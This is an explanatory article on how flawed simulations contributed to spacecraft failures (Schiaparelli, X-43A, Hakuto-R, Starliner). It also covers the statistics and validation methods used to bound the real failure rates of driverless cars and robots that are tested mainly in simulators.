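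These errors inflated the gain margin, which is the factor by which a control system's response could increase before it made the vehicle unstable. Engineers express this margin in decibels (dB), and *m* dB corresponds to a factor of 10^(m/20).

| | Gain margin in roll | Factor before instability |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted before the flight | 8 dB | 2.5 |
| Required | 6 dB | 2.0 |
| Recalculated with corrected models | under 2 dB | under 1.26 |

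The design appeared to exceed its safety requirement but fell far short of it. Yet even the corrected models predicted a stable flight. The investigators could reproduce the accident only by accounting for all the model errors and varying uncertain quantities, such as the aerodynamic forces. The original engineers had not varied these quantities enough.

Reproducing an accident in simulation does not prove its cause, because different combinations of errors can produce the same motion. The investigators could not inspect the wreckage, because it sank in about 1,200 feet of water and nobody tried to recover it. But they tested the fin mechanism physically, put a small-scale model in a wind tunnel, and evaluated 613 possible faults, of which they classed eleven as direct contributors. This work makes their explanation much stronger than a matching simulation alone would have been. The chapters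 containing the board's recommendations are under export control.

### Hakuto-R and a cliff on the Moon

The lunar lander Hakuto-R, built by the Japanese company ispace, crashed on 26 April 2023 because its software rejected correct measurements. The most detailed explanation is ispace's own (2023), so it is less independent than the ESA and NASA inquiries.

As the lander approached its target, it passed over a crater rim with a cliff about 3 km high, and the measured altitude rose sharply. To protect the lander from a broken sensor, the software rejected any measurement too far from the lander's own estimate. It treated the correct altitude as a fault and ignored the sensor from then on.

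The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s and calculated that it had reached the surface when it was still about 5 km up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and, ispace believes, fell to the ground. An object that falls 5 km in lunar gravity hits the ground at about 127 m/s.

The company had simulated the landing many times, but it had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. The simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the new route. In a simulation over smoother ground, the filter would not have rejected a working sensor, so even a perfect model of the lander would have passed the test.

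ispace said it would change the software and simulate a wider range of conditions for its next missions. It did not say how much terrain the earlier simulations included, or whether anyone had proposed testing the new route before launch. The company's statement therefore supports the claim that simulation missed the hazard, but it doesn't show why nobody closed the gap.

### Starliner's divided tests

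Boeing's Starliner capsule launched without a crew on 20 December 2019 and failed to reach the International Space Station. The flight software contained two coding errors, and the way Boeing had set up its simulated tests meant they could not reveal either one. A faulty model of physics was not to blame.

The first error was that Starliner's software read the time from its Atlas V rocket too early, which set the mission clock wrong by about 11 hours. After separating from the rocket, the capsule did not fire its engines when it should have. Controllers got it into a stable orbit, but it could no longer dock with the station.

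John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, explained to reporters in February 2020 that Boeing had simulated the flight in sections. One test ended just after the capsule separated from the rocket and another began at that point, so neither checked whether a clock set during the launch would trigger the engines correctly. According to NASASpaceflight (2020), continuing the first test through the engine firing would have exposed the error. Mulholland said that a complete run from launch to docking would take more than 25 hours, and that the engineers had considered the shorter tests adequate (Weitering, 2020, *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight*).

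The second error was in the software that controlled which thrusters the service module fired. The capsule discards this module before re-entry, and the module has to move clear. Boeing had set aside hardware with the correct thruster assignments for the test, but sent it to New Mexico for an engine test. Engineers instead used an emulator, which imitates the hardware. It came from other Boeing programmes, and nobody had updated it for Starliner.

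Because of the clock failure, engineers checked other parts of the software while the capsule was in orbit. They repeated the thruster test with the right hardware, found the error and sent up a correction before re-entry. Without the correction, the service module could have hit the capsule. NASA's *SpaceX Crew Dragon Arrives for Demo-2 Mission* (2020), a post that also covers the Starliner investigation, states that action from the ground prevented the loss of the spacecraft in both cases.

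NASA found no simple cause for the errors. Mistakes in design and coding had introduced them, and Boeing had several chances to catch them besides simulation. The final review produced 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation, according to the NASA release reproduced in *CST-100 Update* (2020). They included running a complete test before every flight, with as much real flight hardware as possible, and reviewing gaps in the simulations and emulators.

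Starliner's crewed flight in 2024 also had serious thruster problems, and NASA classified the flight as a mishap of the highest category in February 2026. But tests before the 2019 flight had already indicated that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits, according to The Space Review, so simulation had not hidden that risk.

### How the errors got through

Simulation was only one part of each failure. The table separates it from errors in the vehicle's software or design and from project management decisions.

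| Mission | Simulation | Software or design | Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiaparelli | Parachute model too gentle | No check for an impossible angle or altitude | Accepted a sensor without measuring how long its flag lasted |
| X-43A | Wrong fin and aerodynamic models, too little variation | Control system reacted too strongly | Used Pegasus models for a lower trajectory |
| Hakuto-R | Terrain on the new route not adequately included | Filter rejected correct altitudes | Changed the landing site after the design review |
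| Starliner | Tests split up, emulator out of date | Two coding errors | Sent the test hardware elsewhere |

In the last three missions, engineers relied on models or tests made for different conditions. A simulator can calculate a result outside its validation domain without any warning. A developer of driverless cars faces the same problem when it enters a new city, fits different tyres or replaces a camera, because someone has to notice which earlier tests no longer apply.

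Schiaparelli and the X-43A illustrate the risk of using one model both to design a system and to test it. Suppose a developer wants the car from the earlier examples to stop 3 m short of an obstacle. In the simulator, the car stops from 20 m/s in 35 m, so the developer designs it to react when the obstacle is 38 m away. A test in the same simulator then confirms the 3 m margin. If the real car brakes at 7 m/s² instead of the simulated 8 m/s², it needs 38.6 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 2.8 m/s. The test could not have revealed this because it assumed the same braking rate as the design.

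Randomly varying a simulation's inputs can expose a wrong assumption only if that assumption is itself varied, and over a wide enough range. Varying a car's reaction time a thousand times would not reveal an error in how the simulation models its braking. Schiaparelli's engineers varied many inputs, but their model left out a parachute effect, so no combination of inputs could produce it.

The two landers also had safeguards aimed at the wrong fault. Each lander compared a sensor's measurements with its own calculations and treated the sensor as the likely source of any disagreement, but in both cases the sensor was correct. To test this situation, the engineers would have needed to simulate a working sensor together with a wrong calculation, rather than a broken sensor.

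These cases cannot show how often simulation misleads, because agencies investigate failures far more thoroughly than successes. Schiaparelli came close to landing safely even though its parachute model was seriously wrong, and other missions may have succeeded despite errors that nobody has found.

To blame a simulator for a car or drone crash, investigators would need the developer's simulated tests of that situation, the model versions used and the developer's reasons for approving the release. Companies have little incentive to publish such records. Cars also go through track and road tests, so simulation may be only one of several tests that missed a hazard. Even in spaceflight the public record is incomplete. ESA published a shortened version of the Schiaparelli report, and the full list of Starliner recommendations is proprietary.

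## Estimating failure rates from an imperfect simulator

The spaceflight inquiries identified the faults in each simulation after the vehicle was lost, but a car developer has to allow for unknown faults before a release. Physical tests help even when nobody can explain why their results differ from the simulator's, because they show how often the simulator's predictions are wrong.

### What more simulated runs cannot reduce

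When the real system fails a test, the simulated system either fails the same test or passes it. The real failure rate therefore cannot exceed the simulated failure rate plus the probability of a false pass:

P(real failure) = P(both fail) + P(simulation passes, reality fails)

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(simulation passes, reality fails)

A developer can measure the simulated failure rate as precisely as the computing budget allows. But extra simulated runs give no information about how often a scenario that passes in simulation would fail in reality, because these false passes look exactly like correct passes inside the simulator.

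Measuring that term takes paired tests, in which engineers run the same scenario in simulation and physically. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a study of robot control programs, likewise holds that paired measurements should establish a simulator's usefulness, not visual realism alone. The road-mileage calculation, with independent pairs in place of miles, gives the largest share of false passes, d, that is compatible at 95% confidence with seeing none in n pairs:

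(1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05, so d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the technique as well established and typically used in mechanical and electrical engineering. The last column below assumes 50 physical runs a day, the pace of the track experiment with the Lincoln.

| Paired tests without a false pass | Upper limit on false passes | Time on the track |
|---|---|---|
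| 30 | 9.5% | under a day |
| 300 | 1% | 6 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 days |
| 3 million | one in a million | 164 years |

Suppose a developer has 300 clean pairs and adds ten million simulated runs without a failure. The new runs limit the simulated failure rate to 0.00003%. Adding the 1% limit from the pairs gives a limit of 1.00003% on the real failure rate, and even ten billion runs would not bring that below 1%. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so their sum has up to a 10% chance of being wrong. Allowing 2.5% for each restores 95% confidence but raises the limit on the real rate to about 1.2%.

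The simulator is unnecessary in this example. If all 300 simulated tests passed and none was a false pass, the real car also passed all 300, and those passes alone are enough to put an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate. The comparison becomes useful when the developer applies it to a new release that nobody has tested physically. If that release fails 0.1% of its simulated tests, its real failure rate is at most about 1.1%, provided that false passes are no more common than with the old release. The pairs must also be a random sample of the conditions in which the car will drive.

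Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, allow for simulator error when they estimate an upper limit on the real failure rate. They calculate an upper limit on the simulated failure rate from the number of simulated failures, then add α, the most by which the real rate may exceed the simulated one. They tested this on a simulated walking robot by varying the uncertainty in its starting position. The limit held with the intended confidence whenever the change raised the failure rate by no more than α. However, the user has to supply α, which they acknowledge may be difficult.

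Their formulas also show what happens if a developer leaves out the allowance. If a system fails 1% of tests in simulation and 2% in reality, an upper limit that should hold with 95% confidence covers the real rate only about 80% of the time after 300 simulated runs. After 3,000 runs, it does so less than 1% of the time, because more runs bring the limit closer to the simulated rate of 1%.

### Combining many simulated tests with a few real ones

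Simulation can save physical tests when failures are common enough to count. The developer measures the failure rate in a large number of simulated runs and uses n paired tests to correct it:

estimated real rate = simulated failure rate + (false passes − false alarms) / n

For example, suppose 10% of 100,000 simulated runs fail, and 100 paired tests contain three false passes and two false alarms. The estimated failure rate is then 10% + (3 − 2)/100 = 11%.

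Suppose a system has a real failure rate of 10%, and its simulator disagrees with reality in 5% of tests, half of them false passes and half false alarms. With 100 real tests alone, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3.0 percentage points. In the combined estimate, almost all the uncertainty comes from the correction, because the simulated rate is based on so many runs. Each pair of real and simulated results contributes +1 to the correction with a probability of 2.5%, −1 with a probability of 2.5%, and otherwise 0. This gives a variance of 0.05 and a standard error of √(0.05 / 100), or about 2.2 points. Reaching that precision with real tests alone would take 180 tests.

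Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. A close relative, the method of control variates, gives the simulated results a weight that depends on how well they predict the real ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the variance of the estimate with the best weight:

variance = (σ² / n) × [1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)]

Here σ² is the variance of a single real result, ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results, and k is the number of extra simulated runs. In the example, ρ is 0.72, and the best weight reduces the standard error slightly further, to 2.1 points. Simulation can remove at most a fraction ρ² of the variance, or 52% in this example, however large k is.

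Luo and colleagues tested the method on real drives and simulated reconstructions of them. At intersections, the real and simulated values of the nearest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. With 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 extra simulated drives, they estimated the average of this distance as precisely as they would have with 807 real drives alone. The method helped far less with a four-legged robot, whose real and simulated errors in following speed commands had a correlation of only 0.07. With 200 pairs and 400 extra simulated runs, the variance of the estimate fell by 0.3%. A neural network trained to predict the real error from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62, but training it used up 40 to 50 of the pairs, and the variance fell by about 6%.

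The driving result is impressive, but it concerns an average distance, which can be measured on every drive, while most drives have no collisions to count. Luo and colleagues caution that an estimate of the mean may miss what matters for safety. They also caution that real test data often over-represent interesting or dangerous situations, which breaks the assumption of random sampling.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used prediction-powered inference to test a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. Their method, SureSim, returns a confidence interval for the arm's average score on a scale from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (completed task). They tested two control programs: a diffusion policy trained on a single object, and π₀, a general-purpose robot model. Each experiment used 60 paired trials.

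| Control program | Correlation between simulation and reality | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | none |

For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. In the experiment with four starting positions, the researchers reused their simulated objects to produce up to 50,000 runs, but SureSim's interval stopped shrinking within the first 5,000. By then, nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

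The last row of the table is the most relevant to safety because it shows that a simulator can lose its statistical value as the system under test gets better. Without the difficult fourth position, the arm succeeded more often, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained.

SureSim's guarantee holds for any number of trials if the real and simulated objects are random samples from the same population. The experiments did not quite meet this condition, because the physical objects were about 120 toys, while the extra simulated objects came from an online collection that the researchers filtered for similar objects. Control-variate intervals have a different weakness, because they rely on a variance that the user estimates from the data. When Badithela and colleagues compared two simulators, treating one as reality, those intervals could become less reliable as they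 added simulated runs.

Pairing is sometimes impossible, for example when the real data come from an older software release. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network on data from simulations, old releases and drives in other regions to predict the result of a real test, then corrects the predictions with real results kept out of the training. The method reduced the variance by up to 38.4%. The tests used for the correction must come from the conditions in which the system will operate, but the training data need not.

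### Why the gain disappears for rare failures

The example with 100 real tests had a failure rate of 10%, which no developer would accept on the road. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for lower failure rates with the same 5% disagreement.

| Real failure rate | Real tests only | With full correction | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
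| 2.5% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

At 2.5%, every real failure is a false pass in the simulator, so its results don't help predict real failures and the best weight for them is practically zero. Giving them full weight would make the estimate worse.

A better simulator would disagree with real tests less often, but even a constant correlation of 0.72 would only help about as much as doubling the number of real tests. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million would still take more than a million real tests. With only 100 pairs, the chance of seeing a real failure is 0.01%. If no pair disagrees, the usual formula gives a correction of zero with a standard error of zero, as if the simulator were perfect. But by the 3/n rule, false passes could make up as much as 3% of tests.

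*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) presents a method that avoids this false certainty and remains valid however poor the simulators are. For each candidate failure rate, the method tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on every real test before seeing the result. The odds would be fair if the candidate were the true rate. With fair odds, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so if the gambler reaches 20, the candidate is ruled out with 95% confidence. Simulated results are used only to set the size of the bets. Poor simulators lead to poor bets, which leave a wider range of candidates, but the range still contains the true rate with the stated confidence.

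In experiments on artificial data and physical robots, this range was on average 52% narrower than those from other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real tests. Two of the robot studies replayed recorded results and used artificial distributions instead of simulators of the robots, so the bets can be useful even without a detailed model of the machine.

The 3/n rule applies even to perfect bets. Suppose the gambler wants to rule out a failure rate of 1% and stakes everything on a pass each time. At fair odds each pass multiplies the money by 1/0.99, so reaching 20 units takes 299 passes in a row. With a flawless simulator, the gambler could bet this way from the first test but would still need all 299 passes.

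### Importance sampling and accelerated tests

Measuring a very low failure rate takes many runs, even in a simulator. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road and giving their results less weight. If situation x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the test, the weight is p(x) / q(x).

Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the simulated system fails in 1% of these cases and never otherwise, so its failure rate is one in a million encounters. Ten million ordinary runs would produce about ten failures, and the standard error would be about 32% of the estimate. If the developer instead makes half the encounters sharp cut-ins, each cut-in must be weighted by 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 to correct for the oversampling. In 10,000 runs, about 50 fail, and the estimate is 50 × 0.0002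 / 10,000, again one in a million. The standard error is now about 14% of the estimate, with a thousandth as many runs.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments and reported tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary sampling. Choosing the sampling distribution q is difficult because the ideal choice depends on where the system fails, which the test is meant to find out. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes two remedies. Testers can update q as results come in, or keep q and use control variates to adjust the weighted results afterwards.

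A poor choice of q can hide a whole class of failures. In the cut-in example, all 5,000 ordinary encounters passed, but by the 3/n rule their failure rate could still be as high as 0.06%, or 600 in a million. The estimate of one in a million is correct only if the system never fails in ordinary traffic. A single failure among those 5,000 encounters would have had a weight of about 2 and added 200 in a million to the estimate.

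Simulator error is harder to detect than a bad choice of q. Importance sampling moves most of the runs to situations such as hard braking at close range, where tyres are near their limit and developers have few recordings to check their models against. For example, a developer might have recordings of 10,000 drivers braking, only one of whom exceeded 6 m/s². If the traffic model makes such braking ten times rarer for every further 1 m/s², one simulated driver in a million exceeds 8 m/s². If the true factor is five, the real rate is four times as high, but the recordings provide little evidence for distinguishing the two factors.

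Ordinary sampling from the same models would eventually give the same wrong rate. With importance sampling, the developer gets that rate after a few thousand runs, with a small standard error that measures only sampling randomness.

### Searching for failures

Search-based testing looks for failures without estimating their probability. Wehbe and Bak (2025), in *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)*, describe falsification, the usual form. The tester turns the safety requirement into a score, such as the smallest gap between the car and any obstacle. An optimisation program then varies the scenario to lower the score. A negative score means the system has broken the requirement.

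That only works for requirements someone has thought to write down. Wehbe and Bak instead look for rare sequences of events, such as the order in which a gearbox sleeve hits the upper and lower teeth of a gear before engaging. Their program assumes that if several starting conditions lead to the same sequence, any condition between them does too, so it simulates other conditions instead. It needed about 516 simulations on average to find 30 different sequences, while random testing needed 4,358. The assumption is unlikely to hold exactly in real systems, so the program can miss unusual behaviour that occurs only in a small range of starting conditions.

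A rare sequence may also be a fault in the simulator. Such a search would find behaviour like the ball that fell through the floor in OpenModelica. A search for the smallest gap also tends to pick out scenarios in which the simulator underestimates the gap. Suppose 1,000 scenarios all have a real gap of 1.5 m, and the simulator's error varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The most extreme of 1,000 normally distributed errors is typically about 3.2 standard deviations from the average, or 1.6 m. The search would therefore report a collision with an overlap of about 0.1 m, although the car is equally safe in all 1,000 scenarios. Repeating the run would reproduce the same error, because the error is fixed for each scenario.

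### Tuning a controller in the simulator

The same selection effect produces false passes when a developer uses the simulator to choose or train a controller. Suppose 1,000 candidate controllers would all stop the real car half a metre too late. With the same simulator errors, the best one appears to stop about 1.1 m before the obstacle, so the developer picks it and it passes its simulated test.

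Training can also produce controllers that rely on a systematic error in the simulator. A simulator that applies a grip limit of 8 m/s² to braking and cornering separately would allow 8 m/s² of each at once, or 11.3 m/s² in total. Training in that simulator would favour controllers that brake and swerve hard at the same time. A real car would slide if driven this way, because its tyres share their grip between braking and cornering.

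An older controller that brakes first and steers afterwards never relies on the grip that exists only in the simulator. Its simulated and physical tests could agree in 300 out of 300 pairs, and the developer would still have no evidence about the new controller. A false-pass rate measured with one release may therefore not apply to the next.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) studies the case in which a controller trained in simulation is due to replace one that already operates safely. Tangri and Calliess write that deployment decisions currently rest either on "unquantified judgment" or on physical trials of the controller whose safety is in doubt. Their proposed method, Dejavu, is designed to make a series of such replacements probably safe. They tested it on three benchmarks with deliberately miscalibrated simulators.

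Some of a chosen controller's apparent advantage is luck, which statistics can correct for. If a developer calculates an upper limit on the failure rate of each of 20 controllers with 95% confidence and picks the controller with the lowest limit, the confidence in that limit can fall to 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Vincent and colleagues restore the 95% confidence by calculating each limit at about 99.7% confidence. They tested the correction on 20 plans for turning an egg with a simulated robot hand, running each plan 30 times with varying friction and density. The limit for the chosen plan was meant to hold in at least 80% of repeated experiments, and it did so only with the correction.

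This correction accounts for random variation between runs, but not for the simulator's false grip, which is the same in every run. Developers can reduce the risk from false grip by varying uncertain properties during training and by testing the finished controller in a second simulator with a different tyre model. They need new paired tests with the tuned controller to measure the remaining risk.

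### Limiting the error in metres

A pass/fail comparison ignores how close each test came to failing. A conformance bound lets us use that margin because it limits the difference between a simulated measurement and the real one. If the simulated clearance is 1.5 m and the error is at most 1.0 m, the real clearance is at least 0.5 m. With the same error, a simulated clearance of 0.8 m would leave the result undecided, because the real clearance could be zero.

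The error bound has to cover the complete run, and it may apply only to similar runs. If a simulator assumes braking at 8 m/s² and the real car manages 7 m/s², the simulated stopping distance is too short by 3.6 m from 20 m/s and by 8 m from 30 m/s. An error bound derived from runs at 20 m/s would therefore be too small at 30 m/s.

Engineers can derive a bound from the physics, as in the earlier calculation that enclosed every possible stopping distance. For complicated systems, they usually have to sample instead. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) does this for a small wheeled robot, comparing a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator, Gazebo, in four steps.

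1. They choose sample points so that every possible state of the robot (its position and heading) lies close to one of them.
2. At each point, they run the simulator several times for every command and compare the average next state with the model's prediction.
3. They fit a smooth function that is at least as large as every measured difference.
4. They add one margin for states between the points and another for the limited number of runs.

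The first margin requires a limit on how quickly the difference can change from one state to another. If it changes by at most 0.2 m per metre and no state is more than 0.5 m from a sample point, the margin is 0.1 m. The second margin comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which requires a limit on the variance. If the standard deviation is 0.1 m, the average of 80 runs at one point is within 0.05 m of the true average with at least 95% probability.

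An earlier bound of this kind ignored randomness in the simulator, and 44 of 1,000 simulated runs that used it from the same starting point ended in a collision. The new function limits the error of the average next state, so the controller still has to allow for variation around that average. It also compares a model with a simulator, and Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality. To bound the simulator's own error in the same way, engineers would have to place the physical robot at every sample point.

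Conformal prediction does not require a limit on the error's variance or on how quickly the error changes. Engineers run n paired tests and record the error in clearance for each. If the next test comes from the same conditions as the first n, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors, so the chance that it exceeds all the others is at most 1/(n + 1). With 19 pairs, there is at least a 95% chance that the next error will be no larger than the largest one recorded.

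That 95% is an average over all the sets of 19 pairs the engineers might have collected, and the largest error in an unlucky set covers fewer future tests. To be 95% confident that the largest error covers at least 95% of future tests, they need 59 pairs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. Vincent and colleagues use ranked results in a similar way to bound how badly a robot performs in its worst runs.

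Conformal prediction assumes that past and future tests are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new software release or a different city can break this assumption, and so can a search program that picks scenarios because their simulated results are extreme.

Even when the assumption holds, the bound still requires real tests. If the largest error in 59 pairs is 1.0 m and every simulated run has a larger clearance, the real failure rate is at most 5%. Reducing the chance of a larger error on the next test to one in a million would take 999,999 pairs.

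A developer can claim more from fewer tests by assuming a shape for the distribution of errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, an error of 1.5 m has a probability below one in a trillion. But a developer can't use small errors in tyre grip and brake delay to estimate how often the real software fails to detect a pedestrian. At 20 m/s, a one-second detection failure like the one in the Lincoln experiment would add 20 m to the stopping distance.

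## Checking a simulator by verification and validation

Paired tests measure how often a simulator is wrong, but no developer can run enough of them to cover every condition a car will drive in. Assessors therefore also examine how the developer built the simulator and tested its parts.

Ciuffo and colleagues describe such an assessment in guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Manufacturers of driverless vehicles can choose to follow the guidance when they apply for EU approval. It takes many of its scales from two American sources. One is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew out of reforms after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current version is revision B (NASA-STD-7009B), for which NASA (2026) has issued an implementation handbook, but the European guidance still uses scales from the previous revision. The other source is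 *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007), from Sandia National Laboratories, where engineers use simulation to assess nuclear weapons.

### Intended use and consequences

The developer first writes down what the simulator is for. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest a scale based on certification credit, which an authority gives when it accepts simulated results in place of physical tests.

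| Level | What the developer uses simulation for |
|---|---|
| 1. De-risking | Learning about the system, with no certification credit |
| 2. Critical point analysis | Exploring the system's behaviour and selecting the critical tests |
| 3. Partial credit | Certifying part of the test range, with additional physical tests |
| 4. Full credit | Replacing physical certification tests |

Fremont and colleagues used simulation at level 2 to choose seven tests to repeat on a track. A false pass at that level may leave a dangerous test off the list. At level 4, no physical certification tests remain to expose a false pass.

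The intended use also determines which parts of the simulator need checking. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, permits idealised perception in its virtual tests. A model that qualifies for those tests may be good enough to judge a car's braking, but it provides no evidence that the car would detect a pedestrian.

The developer then rates how much harm a wrong decision could cause and how much the simulation influences that decision. NASA rates both on five levels. Influence is negligible if there are ample tests of the real system in its real environment, and controlling if the simulation is the only evidence. When a wrong decision could kill someone, the simulation should meet the whole standard if its influence is moderate or higher. Below that, the project's managers and NASA's technical authority decide how much of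 the standard to apply.

Suppose a developer has tested a new driving release only in simulation, but an older release has driven millions of miles. If the older release counts as a similar system, the simulation's influence is significant, the second-highest level. If it doesn't, and no other model is available, the influence is controlling. Either way, the simulation should meet the whole standard.

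Ciuffo and colleagues also accept a method from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. The method rates a software tool by whether its faults could affect the product and how likely someone is to notice them. Faults in a simulator can easily go unnoticed because engineers rarely investigate passed tests.

### Verifying the code and the calculations

Code verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly. The software's producer usually does this, but the car manufacturer has to obtain the evidence. NASA warns that users of commercial software sometimes neglect this step.

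The easiest way to check a simulator is to run it on a problem with a known solution, such as a car that brakes from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 m. Most useful equations have no known solution, so engineers can invent one and change the equation to fit it, which is called the method of manufactured solutions. This method can be used to test the brake model from the earlier example, in which the deceleration w changes at a rate of (8 − w) / 0.04.

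1. The engineer chooses any smooth function as the solution, such as w = 8t². No real brake behaves like this, but it doesn't have to.
2. The chosen function changes at a rate of 16t, whereas the brake equation gives (8 − 8t²) / 0.04 = 200 − 200t².
3. The engineer adds the difference, 16t − 200 + 200t², to the equation in the program. The exact solution is now 8t².
4. The program solves the changed equation, and any deviation from 8t² is its own error.

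Repeating the run with half the time step gives the order of accuracy, p:

p = log₂(error with step h / error with step h/2)

Semi-implicit Euler was 1 m off with steps of 0.1 s and 0.5 m off with steps of 0.05 s, so p = log₂(2) = 1, as expected for that method. With a fourth-order solver, halving the step should cut the error by a factor of about 16, which gives p = 4. If the error only halves, the program probably contains a bug, even though its results look reasonable and improve with smaller steps.

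These methods don't cover the whole simulator. A smooth invented solution never triggers the collision check, so that code goes untested. The engineer also needs access to the equations. According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026), suppliers often deliver models in a compiled form that keeps the equations secret.

The developer must also estimate the numerical error in the runs that will serve as evidence. This step, called solution verification, includes halving the time step, tightening the solver's tolerance and checking the effect of rounding. Oberkampf and colleagues also include human mistakes, because a correct program still gives a wrong answer if someone enters the wrong tyre file. NASA suggests having the program log every input so that engineers can compare it with what they meant to enter. At the highest level of the Sandia model,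 an independent party reproduces the important simulations.

### Finding the inputs that matter

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input affects the result. For the braking car, an uncertainty of 0.1 s in the reaction time changes the stopping distance by 2 m. An uncertainty of 0.8 m/s² in the deceleration changes it by about 2.5 m. An uncertainty of 0.2 m/s in the speed changes it by only 0.6 m. The developer should therefore spend more effort on measuring grip than on calibrating the speedometer.

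These figures apply only near the chosen starting values. Suppose a sensor detects obstacles 80 m away and the car needs 35 m to stop. Shortening the detection range by 1 m changes nothing, so the range appears irrelevant. But if fog reduces the range to 30 m, the car can't stop before it reaches the obstacle.

Barbedienne and colleagues describe methods that cover the whole range of each input. In the Morris method, engineers pick a random set of input values, change one input at a time and record the effect. They repeat this from other random sets. An input with a large average effect is important, and one whose effect varies widely either acts non-linearly or interacts with other inputs. With 30 inputs and 20 starting sets, this takes 20 × 31 = 620 runs. Sobol indices give the share of the result's variance that comes from each input or combination of inputs. Calculating them for the same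 30 inputs with 1,000 starting sets would take about 32,000 runs.

Like the random variation of Schiaparelli's inputs, sensitivity analysis cannot reveal an effect that the model leaves out.

### Validating the parts and the whole

Ciuffo and colleagues recommend validating each submodel separately and then the complete toolchain. For a vehicle model, the physical tests include coasting, braking at different pedal positions and sudden steering movements. For a lane-keeping camera, engineers first check the simulated lens and exposure, then the contrast between lane markings and road, and finally whether the perception software detects the same lanes in simulation as in reality.

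They can validate the whole toolchain in three stages.

1. The simulated car follows the path of a recorded drive, and engineers compare the simulated sensor data with the real data.
2. The car follows the same path, and they compare what the perception software detects.
3. The ADS drives the simulated car itself, and they compare the complete drives.

If the results agree in the first two stages but not in the third, engineers should look at the vehicle model, the timing or the reactions of other road users. Comparing only complete drives would not narrow down the cause.

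Barbedienne and colleagues point out that a simulator can be too inaccurate even when each of its submodels is accurate enough on its own. Suppose a developer allows each submodel an error of up to 1 m in stopping distance. The real brakes respond 0.04 s later than the model, which adds 0.8 m. They also decelerate at 7.8 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², which adds 0.6 m, and the real sensor detects the obstacle when the car is 0.8 m closer to it. Each submodel is within its limit, but together they understate the stopping distance by 2.2 m, so a car that stops 2 m short of the obstacle in simulation would hit it in reality.

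Testing only the whole car can also miss errors. In the earlier calibration example, the wrong reaction time and wrong deceleration cancelled each other at 20 m/s, so a whole-car test at that speed would have missed both. This is why Ciuffo and colleagues want both kinds of validation, with different scenarios from those used for calibration.

### Measures of agreement and how they mislead

Engineers need a number for how closely a simulated signal s matches a real signal r at N moments. Ciuffo and colleagues list several, including these four:

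- Root mean square error (RMSE) = √(Σ(s − r)² / N)
- Maximum error = the largest value of |s − r|
- Pearson correlation = Σ(s − s̄)(r − r̄) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(r − r̄)²), where s̄ and r̄ are the averages
- Sprague–Geers error = √(M² + P²), where M = √(Σs² / Σr²) − 1 measures the difference in size and P = (1/π) × arccos(Σsr / √(Σs² × Σr²)) the difference in shape and timing

In the earlier example, the car starts 36 m from an obstacle. In simulation, it brakes at 8 m/s² and stops 1 m short. The real car brakes at 7 m/s² and hits the obstacle at 6 m/s. The table compares the distance to the obstacle in the two runs, from the start until the real car hits it 2.5 s later.

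| Measure | Result | Perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.8 m | 0 m |
| Maximum error | 2.0 m | 0 m |
| Pearson correlation | 0.9996 | 1 |
| Sprague–Geers error | 0.016 | 0 |

The correlation and the Sprague–Geers error look excellent because the distance starts at 36 m and the large early values dominate the sums. The RMSE is smaller than the simulated car's 1 m of clearance, so it might not worry anyone. Only the maximum error exceeds the clearance and indicates that the pass is unsafe.

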